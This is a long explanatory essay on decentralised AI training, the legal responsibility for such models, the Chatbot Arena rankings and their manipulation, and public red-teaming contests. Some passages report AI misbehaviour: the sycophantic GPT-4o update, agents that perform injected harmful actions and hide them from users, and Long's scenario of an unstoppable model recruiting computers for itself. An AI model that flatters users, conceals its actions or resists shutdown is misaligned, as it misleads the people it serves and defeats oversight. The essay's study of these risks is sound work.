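A language model passes text through a series of layers, each transforming the numbers it receives from the layer before. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that spreads these layers over many computers. Between 14 May and 23 June 2026, Pluralis used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text. The model's 32 layers formed seven stages, and each computer held one stage.

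1. A program called a trainer, which held no parameters itself, sent the passage to a computer with the first stage and received the results.
2. The trainer forwarded those results to a computer with the second stage, and so on up to the seventh, which calculated the loss.
3. The trainer went back through the same computers in reverse order, and each worked out how its own parameters should change.
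4. Once the computers holding a stage had together processed 2,048 passages, each adjusted its own copy of that stage.

Several computers held a copy of each stage, so training continued when one dropped out. To keep the copies similar, the system averaged 5% of their parameters every 20 steps, so each parameter was averaged once every 400 steps.

The results that pass between stages are normally too large to send quickly over a home connection. One passage produces 4,096 × 5,120 numbers of 32 bits each, or about 671 million bits, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second. Pluralis designed the model so that its software could compress these results 100-fold and restore them exactly.

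Because each computer stored only a slice, people could join with a single gaming card, whereas Covenant AI had expected eight data-centre processors from each participant. In total, 330 outside computers took part, about 60 at a time; they joined 669 times and left 607 times. The network processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional cluster with the same computing power. Its training loss stayed slightly above that of a centrally trained reference model, which ran for less than half as long. This is good evidence that the method copes with unreliable computers, but it doesn't show how capable the model is. It also doesn't show whether the compressed design reduces quality, because the reference model used the same design.

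Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the model's full weights, but in this run Pluralis did. It supplied every copy of the first and last stages and four computers for each stage in between, did all the averaging, and saved copies of the stages in its own cloud storage. It also decided who could join, admitting 208 of 612 applicants and rejecting the rest mostly because it had capped the number of places. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's technical section that the run "was not decentralized".

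### Making stolen slices useless

Pluralis wants contributors to own shares in a model and earn money when people use it. Nobody would pay them if a participant could copy the whole model and offer it more cheaply. An attacker could try to copy it by joining repeatedly under different names and collecting a new part of the model each time, which is a Sybil attack spread over weeks.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025) proposes to defeat this attack by continually changing the slices in ways that cancel out. Suppose the first slice multiplies its input by 6 and the second by 0.5, so together they multiply by 3. The first computer picks a random number, say 2, and multiplies its parameter by it, while the second divides its parameter by it. The parameters become 12 and 0.25, which still multiply to 3. Both computers then delete the 2. Next time the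 random number is 5, and the parameters become 60 and 0.05. An attacker who copied the first slice at the beginning and the second at the end has 6 and 0.05, which multiply to 0.3 instead of 3.

In a real model, the parameters form large tables of numbers (matrices), and so does the random change. If V is the last table of one stage, U the first table of the next and T the random table, then V becomes VT and U becomes T⁻¹U, where T⁻¹ is the table that undoes T. The combined effect stays the same, because

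(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU

For a language model with one billion parameters, T had 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, which makes it too large to guess. Newcomers must also wait before they receive a slice, so an attacker cannot leave and rejoin between two consecutive changes.

Long and colleagues applied 10,000 such changes to two small language models, and the models predicted text as well as before. The changes also had almost no effect on the loss when the team trained three versions of GPT-2, an old, small language model. The team then simulated an attack by joining slices of a model taken at different times. The joined model was no better than an untrained one, and repairing it took at least 60% of the computation needed to train from scratch.

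That would deter most thieves, but it falls short of the company's original aim. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) had defined an unextractable model as one that costs more to copy than to train. The tests also ran on single machines, and the defence assumes that most participants are honest. The settings listed for Pluralis-8B include no such changes, so the public run did not test them.

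### Who could correct or stop it

| Arrangement | Who could correct a fault | Who could stop the model everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Private model on a company's servers | The company | The company, or a government that can compel it |
| Published parameters | Anyone, but only in their own copy | Nobody |
| Pluralis-8B during training | Pluralis | Pluralis |
| Unextractable model with no coordinator | Participants, under whatever rules they have agreed | Participants, if enough of them act together |

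Pluralis could have stopped its run most simply by switching off its own computers, which held the only copies of the model's first and last stages. It also issued the short-lived digital credentials that participants' computers required from one another, so it could exclude any computer by not renewing its credential.

Pluralis intends to give up some of this control. Its *What is Agora?* describes a September 2026 test with a larger model, in which participants' computers passed results directly to one another instead of through central trainers.

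Long calls the loss of an off switch the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of his proposal. A data centre's owner can shut down a model by cutting the power, but a model spread across many computers keeps running as long as enough of them remain online. If the model earns money for its participants, they have a reason to keep their computers connected. Long also raises the possibility of a model persuasive enough to recruit new computers for itself.

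He writes that all participants would have to withdraw at about the same time, which is slightly too pessimistic. Suppose a model has seven stages, each held by 20 computers. Shutting down 133 of the 140 computers might leave one copy of every stage, so the model would still run, though slowly. But shutting down the 20 that hold any one stage would stop it, unless somebody had a usable backup. The authorities would need to know which computers those were and reach them before the network copied the stage elsewhere.

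Long also suggests that, in an emergency, outsiders could sabotage a model still in training by joining the network and deliberately submitting bad updates. If the network could verify every contribution efficiently and reliably, it would be well protected against poisoning, but outsiders could no longer stop it this way. Long thinks they might then have to resort to physical measures, such as cutting communication lines.

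Long and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could not inspect or disable the parameters of an unextractable model, and that people could use this to host harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and enforce rules on its use. This could work, but only if the group could cut off a user or pause the model, and someone would have to build those powers into the network before training began.

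### The argument that risk falls anyway

Despite all this, Long concludes that decentralisation lowers the overall risk from advanced AI. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion because he founded and runs Pluralis, whose funding Weiss (2025) reported in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*. His admission about the off switch is therefore more persuasive than his reassurances, though some of those have merit.

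The best of them concerns safeguards. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can retrain it to answer requests that its developers trained it to refuse. Nobody has a full copy of an unextractable model, so changing it requires the agreement of other participants. If the technique holds up, such a model would be harder to misuse than a published one of the same ability. It would have no such advantage over a model on a company's private servers, which users can't retrain freely either.

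Public training methods would not remove the danger of hidden faults, although Long also argues that they would, because everyone would know which data and algorithms went into the model. Anyone can read the FineWeb collection that Pluralis drew on, but nobody can check trillions of words for a few hundred poisoned documents. A participant can also depart from the published method. To guard against this, Pluralis relies on a central gatekeeper to check that each computer runs unmodified software.

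His argument about competition depends on scale. He reasons that if pooled networks could gather far more computing power than any company, developers would gain more by cooperating than by racing. He points to Bitcoin, whose computers drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while the 350,000 H100 processors that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw 0.24 gigawatts. But Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train AI models. All the hardware behind Pluralis-8B, including the company's own, had roughly the rated computing power of 40 H100s. The run could have been bigger, because Pluralis had limited the number of places, but 612 applicants are far too few to change how the largest companies behave.

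Even a successful network might not spread power widely. Long proposes giving participants ownership in proportion to the computing power they supply, and he notes that large data centres could join. A company that supplied most of the computing power would then own most of the model. Several such networks could also race against one another, as companies do now.

### Harder to detect and to count

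Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, but warn that it could weaken the main methods governments have for overseeing AI training. These methods rely on training an advanced model needing a large, conspicuous data centre, as it has so far. A developer could avoid attention by splitting a training run among several cloud companies, a tactic the paper calls compute structuring. For example, if a law applied above 10²⁵ calculations, a developer could split a run of 3 × 10²⁵ equally among four cloud companies, and each would see only 0.75 × 10²⁵.

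The cloud companies could look for groups of computers that regularly exchange large amounts of data, but they would have to share information with one another to see the whole pattern. Infrequent synchronisation during training makes the pattern harder to detect, and a developer could disguise it further by varying the timing.

The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider such fears overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own data centres with enough computing power for a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of computing power. The article cautions that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts at tasks, would be easier to spread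 over small sites because it needs less communication between processors.

Heim and Pilz are probably right about frontier models for now, since the open runs are still far below that scale. Their argument mostly concerns distributed training, where one owner uses many sites. Projects like Agora are easy to detect for a different reason. They have to advertise to recruit strangers, and Pluralis even published a live dashboard of its run. Secrecy is therefore mainly a concern when a single developer splits up a run to avoid the rules, while the lack of an off switch is mainly a concern with open networks.

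Kryś and colleagues also point out that governments keep some control over a model after its parameters are published, because running it for large numbers of people still takes specialised data centres where they can intervene. A network that supplied its own computers would remove that opportunity. They recommend judging decentralised AI by how much danger it adds to what already exists. If decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and defences improve, governments may not need to intervene.

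### One switch for everybody

When one company controls a model, a government can shut it off effectively. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

Only one company supplied both models, so the government could make them unavailable with an order to that company. Customers who depended on them then had no other supplier for 19 days, whether or not the order was justified. A hacker or a technical failure at the company could have had the same effect. If thousands of people had been running the models on their own computers, the order would have been much harder to enforce, and their work would have been much less likely to be interrupted.

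Agora's credentials could offer a compromise. Pluralis alone signs them now, but five independent bodies could share the task, with any three able to renew a credential. The network would then keep running if two of them failed, but would stop if three refused to sign. This would work only while participants used software that checked the credentials, and a determined group could remove the check from its own computers.

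### Whom European law would hold responsible

The EU's AI Act places most duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, broadly the party that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as the provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, when a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. A website that only hosts the model does not become its provider.

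This rule would be fairly easy to apply to existing projects. Pluralis and Covenant AI designed their models, chose the training data and ran the projects, so each would be the obvious candidate. It would be much harder to apply the rule to a network with no coordinator, whose participants might have no contract with one another and no shared legal identity. A regulator would have nobody to contact unless a company sold access to the model in Europe.

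A provider's duties depend partly on how much computation went into training the model. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the law presumes the model has "high impact capabilities", and its provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The table compares Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B with both thresholds.

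| Model | Calculations | Above 10²³? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 3.1 × 10²² | No | No |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | No |

Covenant-72B therefore used about a twentieth of the computation that triggers the stricter duties. If the largest decentralised runs kept growing 20-fold a year, as Epoch AI found they had since 2020, they would reach that threshold about a year after Covenant-72B.

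Dividing training among many computers does not lower the total computation. Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train the model. The difficulty is finding someone who knows that total. Pluralis could report it because its monitoring system added up everyone's contributions, whereas a cloud company that hosted a few of the computers would see only its own share.

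The same article lets the Commission change the thresholds as technology develops. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that dozens of models would soon pass 10²⁵ and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Raising the threshold would spare many ordinary models the stricter duties, but it would also let decentralised projects grow much larger before those duties applied.

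### Whose data, and whose duty

Data protection law assigns responsibility differently. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation places the main duties on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. Parties that make these decisions together are joint controllers. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties.

In its guidance on developing AI, the French data protection regulator, CNIL, gives the example of several university hospitals that use the same federated learning method to train a model on medical images. Each hospital was originally the sole controller of its own patients' records. Because the hospitals choose the purpose, method and data together, they become joint controllers of the training, even though the records stay on site.

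Joint controllers must agree on how to divide their duties, such as informing patients and answering their requests. Whatever they agree, a patient can exercise their rights against any of the hospitals. If several controllers are responsible for the same harm, the patient can claim full compensation from any one of them, which can then recover the others' shares. This suits federated learning because patients don't have to work out which hospital's update caused the harm.

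It would suit an open network less well. Someone who lends Pluralis a gaming card chooses neither the training data nor the purpose, so if the work involves personal data, they are probably closer to a processor than a controller. The regulation requires a contract between controller and processor, which is hard to arrange with anonymous participants who come and go.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. The Board stated that a regulator may order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed data if milder measures are not enough. A company that holds all of a model's parameters can carry out such an order, but each participant in an unextractable model could delete only its own slice of them.

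### The problem of many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum examined why people often escape blame for harm caused by computers. One reason is what she calls the problem of many hands. We usually blame someone who both caused the harm and was at fault, but when a large group builds a system, there may be no one who meets both conditions. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The causes included programming errors, missing safety devices and poor handling of the first accident reports, and involved many people.

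A jointly trained model has more contributors than one trained by a single party. Suppose such a model gives dangerous medical advice. An anonymous author may have written the false claim behind it, the people filtering the data may have missed that claim, the owners of hundreds of computers may have helped adjust the parameters, and a company may have offered the model to patients without testing it. Most of these contributors could honestly say that they did nothing unusual.

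Nissenbaum proposed strict liability as one way to keep producers accountable. It makes a producer pay for harm without proof that it was careless, which gives it a reason to prevent faults, whichever employee or supplier might cause them. The AI Act's rule for consortia similarly identifies a responsible party without first tracing the cause of a particular fault. Both approaches need an identifiable organisation with enough control to prevent the harm. The simplest way to provide one for an open network would be to require, before training starts, a named legal entity with a working means of stopping the model.

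### Contributions that can be removed

FlexOlmo, a design that the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI published in July 2025, makes individual contributions easier to trace. It is a mixture of experts, a model made of several modules and a router that sets how much each module influences each word.

The institute first trains a module on public data. Each data owner receives a copy and trains a new module alongside it on private text, while the public module stays fixed. The owner then sends back the new module instead of the text. Because every new module was trained to work with the same public one, the institute can combine them without training them together. Anyone running the model can later leave out a module without retraining.

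The researchers tested models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Adding the owners' modules to the public module improved performance by an average of 41% in relative terms. The combined model also did 10.1% better on average than separately trained models merged by earlier methods. Removing the module trained on news lowered performance on a news task but left it about the same on most others.

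Federated averaging mixes a hospital's past updates into every parameter of the shared model. In FlexOlmo, by contrast, each owner's module stays separate, and no other owner's module has learned from it. If the model produces a harmful answer, an investigator can repeat the question with each module switched off in turn. The result may still be ambiguous, because several modules can contribute to one word.

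The institute's researchers acted as the data owners, using seven collections chosen to resemble private data, so they did not test whether real companies would trust one another's modules. Modules can also leak training data. In one test, the researchers recovered a little under 1% of the training passages they tried to extract, and they suggest that owners with sensitive data use differential privacy. Removing a module from the official model does not remove it from copies people have already downloaded, and nobody can remove the public module without breaking the rest.

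Pluralis could not easily adopt the same remedy. A FlexOlmo model still works without one owner's module, but a model split into stages needs every stage to run, and each stage of Pluralis-8B combined the work of many computers.

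## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by public vote

A company that trains a model alone can still let thousands of outsiders judge it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched Chatbot Arena for this purpose in 2023. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena works. A visitor types any request and sees answers from two models side by side. They can continue the conversation for as long as they like before picking the better answer, calling it a tie or rejecting both. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes, so their reputations can't influence the choice. Visitors use the models for free, which gives them a reason to come.

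### From votes to a ranking

Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also produces rankings in sports and online games. It gives each model i a score Rᵢ, and the chance that voters prefer model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

Software looks for the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most likely. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

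If model A has a score of 1,300 and model B has 1,200, the chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so B would also have a 64% chance against a model C with 1,100. The formula gives A a 76% chance against C, even if the two have never been compared directly. This is how Arena can rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair.

### What voting adds to fixed tests

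Most tests of language models use a fixed list of questions with known answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue that such questions can leak into training data, and that many everyday tasks have no single correct answer. Arena's questions keep changing because visitors supply them. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, in more than 100 languages. When software sorted their requests into 600 topics, the largest topic contained only 1% of the requests. With so many voters, developers also had no single examiner whose tastes they could study.

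To check the quality of the votes, two graduate students at Berkeley judged a sample of the same comparisons without seeing the models' names. They spent three to five minutes on each and looked up factual claims. Each comparison was between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and one of two weaker models.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters agreed with each expert | Experts agreed with each other | GPT-4-Turbo's win rate among voters | Its win rate according to each expert |
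|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8%, 77.8% | 89.8% | 81.2% | 89.4%, 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8%, 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.3% | 82.5%, 89.4% |

Voters agreed with the experts somewhat less often than the experts agreed with each other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Random mistakes pull win rates towards 50% without changing the order of the models, but mistakes that many voters share can change the order. For example, many people may prefer longer answers, and Arena offers a version of its ranking that corrects for length.

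The check is encouraging but fairly easy to pass, since GPT-4-Turbo was clearly better than both opponents. It doesn't show that voters can rank two nearly equal models correctly.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, asked how many votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. They used an approximation to find the most influential votes, deleted them and recalculated the scores. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two changed the top-ranked model.

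In those two votes, one version of GPT-4 had unexpectedly lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without these losses, it moved ahead of another version of GPT-4. Unlikely results have a large influence under Bradley-Terry. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as strongly as a win pushes it up.

Other rankings varied widely in how easily their leader changed.

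| Ranking | Who judged | Results removed to change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 9 of 49,938 |
| NBA basketball | Nobody (real games) | 17 of 109,892 |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 |

MT-bench uses 80 questions written to separate strong models from weak ones, which probably helps as much as the expert judges do. Huang and colleagues suggest that public platforms ask voters how confident they are, filter out requests that don't distinguish between models, and send specialised questions to people who can judge the answers.

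The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the researchers searched for the most damaging votes and the two leading models were versions of the same product with almost equal scores. A user would have lost little by choosing either. But first place is valuable publicity, and a lead this small is no evidence that one model is better.

### Rigging the vote

Blind voting prevents favouritism only if voters can't recognise the models. Two studies in 2025 showed that software could often identify a model from its writing, which would let an attacker vote for a chosen model. Both studies tested their attacks on offline copies of the ranking, so they did not corrupt the real one.

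*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking, counting only comparisons in which the attacker's chosen model appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a given model appeared in only about 1% of comparisons. An attacker would therefore have to go through more than 10,000 comparisons to raise a low-ranked model by one place, and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked one.

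Min and colleagues found a more efficient method. Because the software calculates all the scores together, a vote between two other models can also affect the chosen model's rank, for instance by lowering a rival just above it. The attacker can therefore use nearly every comparison. The researchers simulated this with 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. With 20,000 rigged votes, their method raised a model by about ten places, compared with about four for the simpler attack, and a few hundred votes were sometimes enough to improve a model's rank. The models they promoted typically started at around 92nd place, so the results are weaker evidence of how hard it would be to reach first.

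The platform's developers worked on defences with the first study's researchers. Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting speed, and software to detect malicious users. The developers then began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. These measures make a Sybil attack more expensive.

Detecting a dishonest voter from the votes alone is harder. In an early test by Chiang and colleagues, one setting of their detector caught 13 of 25 suspicious users and wrongly flagged one of 25 normal ones. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a strongly expected result, but their attack still moved its target model up at least six places. Such a filter also discards honest votes for a model that was expected to lose, much as Krum rejected honest participants with unusual pictures.

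Careless voters can distort the rankings without meaning to. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most serious criticism of Arena concerned its operators. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models and competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this, and their complaint began with Cohere's experience on the platform.

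**Private testing.** Developers could enter unreleased models under false names, see the scores, and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google tested ten between January and March. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that the developer with 27 variants made one public, and it ranked second.

Choosing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality, because every score is partly luck. If a company enters 27 identical copies of one model and each score has a typical error of 10 points, the best copy will score about 20 points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, one scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

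LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can hide its lower scores benefits from ordinary noise. LMArena had a better reply to the paper's simulations, in which private testing raised the best score by 50 points or more. The size of that gain depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. LMArena estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would add about 11 points, and that the advantage would disappear as new votes came in after release.

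New votes remove luck, but not an advantage that comes from suiting Arena's voters. Meta's public entry was a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one people could download. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version and said it would update its rules. The Decoder reports that Arena's operators still defended testing before release, saying it is a good thing if this helps models suit the preferences of millions of people.

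**Unequal access to data.** Every comparison also gives developers examples of what people ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters shared 29.7%. This was partly because Arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

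LMArena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of comparisons, not the 8.8% it said the paper claimed. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only fully open-source models. Adding models with downloadable parameters brings the paper's own total to 38.6%.

To measure how much the data helped, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests from Arena, and an AI model judged the answers.

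| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The experiment wasn't run on the live site, as LMArena rightly says, but it does show that a model can become much better at handling typical Arena requests without gaining knowledge. Those requests are also less fresh than the platform's design suggests, since 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

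**Retired models.** Arena had officially retired 47 models, but Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that old results still apply, but the share of requests in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50%. A model that Arena retired early would keep a score based mostly on English and get no credit for being good at Russian. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the other three.

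These problems could all have arisen with honest, careful voters. Publishing only the best of 27 scores would have inflated the result even if every voter had been an expert. Arena had spread the judging among a huge number of people, but its operators still decided who could test in private, which models appeared most often, and which scores the public saw. More voters would have reduced the role of luck without changing who made those decisions.

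### What Arena changed

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as it had room for. It also promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests the old policy had not been clear. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had used private testing.

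They made five recommendations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its rules as of 30 April 2026, adopts some of them.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, as long as Arena has capacity |
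| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such requirement |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty fastest | Roughly equal chances, but new and leading models may appear more often; the calculation corrects for this |
| List every retired model | A public list |

If a developer tested a model privately, Arena now marks the model's score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes after release. A developer that offers a model early on Arena must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. These rules deal well with lucky scores and special versions like Meta's, but do less about unequal data. Arena shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models, so developers that test more still get more data.

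Arena has also become a large business. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports that the project became a company in April 2025 and began selling evaluations that September. By June 2026 these sales were bringing in $100 million a year (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). A smaller rival, Yupp, had closed in March despite attracting more than 1.3 million users.

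Arena sells services to companies whose products it ranks. This gives it a reason to keep large developers happy, though it doesn't prove the ranking is biased. Arena publishes the code that calculates the scores, which is a safeguard, but it releases only a fraction of the votes, so outsiders can check the method more easily than the final ranking.

### Do people prefer safer answers?

Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that their study measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. Voting can even work against safety, since someone who asks for dangerous instructions may vote for the model that supplies them. People also judge an answer as soon as they read it, before they can find out whether its advice was good. Most Arena visitors are AI enthusiasts and researchers, who may not notice what would harm a more vulnerable user.

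OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, which score responses on qualities such as correctness and safety. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The weight given to each signal can decide which reply wins. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply wins by 0.76 to 0.54. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

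OpenAI believes something like this happened. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal from user ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. In some cases, the model's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse.

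The company also relied on users when it decided to release the update. A small group had tried the new model and appeared to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. It completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

These users were rating ChatGPT's answers rather than voting on Arena, but both methods reward what people like at the moment of reading. Most people like being agreed with, so their errors are correlated, and more ratings would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. A few experts noticed a problem that the average ratings did not show. But feedback from users after the release did help OpenAI recognise it, and because one company controlled the model, OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly. OpenAI has since said it will block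 a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when users like the model.

Arena has begun to rank safety-related behaviour separately. The IT之家 report from October describes a new alignment ranking, which checks whether models take actions nobody asked for, misattribute statements or facts, or falsely claim to have finished a task. In the preliminary results, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Asking about specific faults should reveal more about safety than asking which answer is better. But users can easily miss a false claim that a task is finished, so the ranking's accuracy will depend on how well Arena can check the work.

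## Public contests to find faults in models

A search for faults can succeed even if nearly everyone who takes part finds nothing, while a vote gives the right answer only if most voters are right. If ten visitors to Chatbot Arena spot a dangerous error and a hundred miss it, the hundred outvote the ten. In a contest to find faults, any one of the ten can report the error, however many others missed it. Security specialists call this red-teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before a real attacker does.

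Suppose n people each have a chance p of finding a certain fault, and their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each participant has an independent 1% chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 63% with 100 participants and 99.3% with 500. But if all 500 copy the same method from an online forum, they succeed or fail together, and the chance stays at 1%. If they use ten different methods between them, it is 9.6%.

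Who takes part can therefore matter more than how many people do. Suppose a fault appears only when someone writes in Welsh, and each Welsh speaker has an independent 30% chance of finding it. A crowd of 1,000 that includes ten Welsh speakers has a 97% chance of finding the fault, while a crowd of 10,000 with no Welsh speakers has no chance.

Dishonest participants also do less damage in a contest than in a vote. A Sybil attacker with a thousand fake accounts could swamp the judges with worthless reports, but could not create faults in the model.

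### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, searched for faults in leading companies' language models. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023) called this the first public red-teaming of such models. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* lists 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 164,208 messages, or about eight conversations per person. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, the organisers brought in 220 community college students and others from groups that usually have little say in new technology.

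Participants had two and a half days and a choice of 21 challenges. KQED's *Thousands of Hackers Just Tried to Break AI Chatbots at Def Con* (2023) describes one in which a participant got a chatbot to reveal a confidential credit card number. The organisers awarded 20 points for making a model produce false claims about a historical political figure or event, and 50 for making it show bias against a group of people. One organiser, Austin Carson, told KQED that people with different backgrounds think and phrase things differently. This is also the argument for variety in the Welsh example.

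Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, reported that the organisers shared the results with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence later published an analysis, quoted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge*. Its authors describe their work as independent, but some of them worked for the AI companies Cohere and Google, and Google's model was among the eight tested. The companies that had helped design the event also saw the analysis before publication.

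The totals measure effort rather than faults found, and no group of professional testers attempted the same challenges for comparison. The exercise is good evidence that thousands of newcomers can test models in a weekend, but weaker evidence that they find faults experts would miss.

### Attacking agents for prize money

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, ran a much larger contest with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. It tested agents with tools such as email and online shops. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how participants tried to make anonymous agents break rules in simulated workplaces, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Software judged the submissions, and participants could appeal to human experts.

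A smaller contest in late 2025 focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted most attacks as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its reply.

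| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
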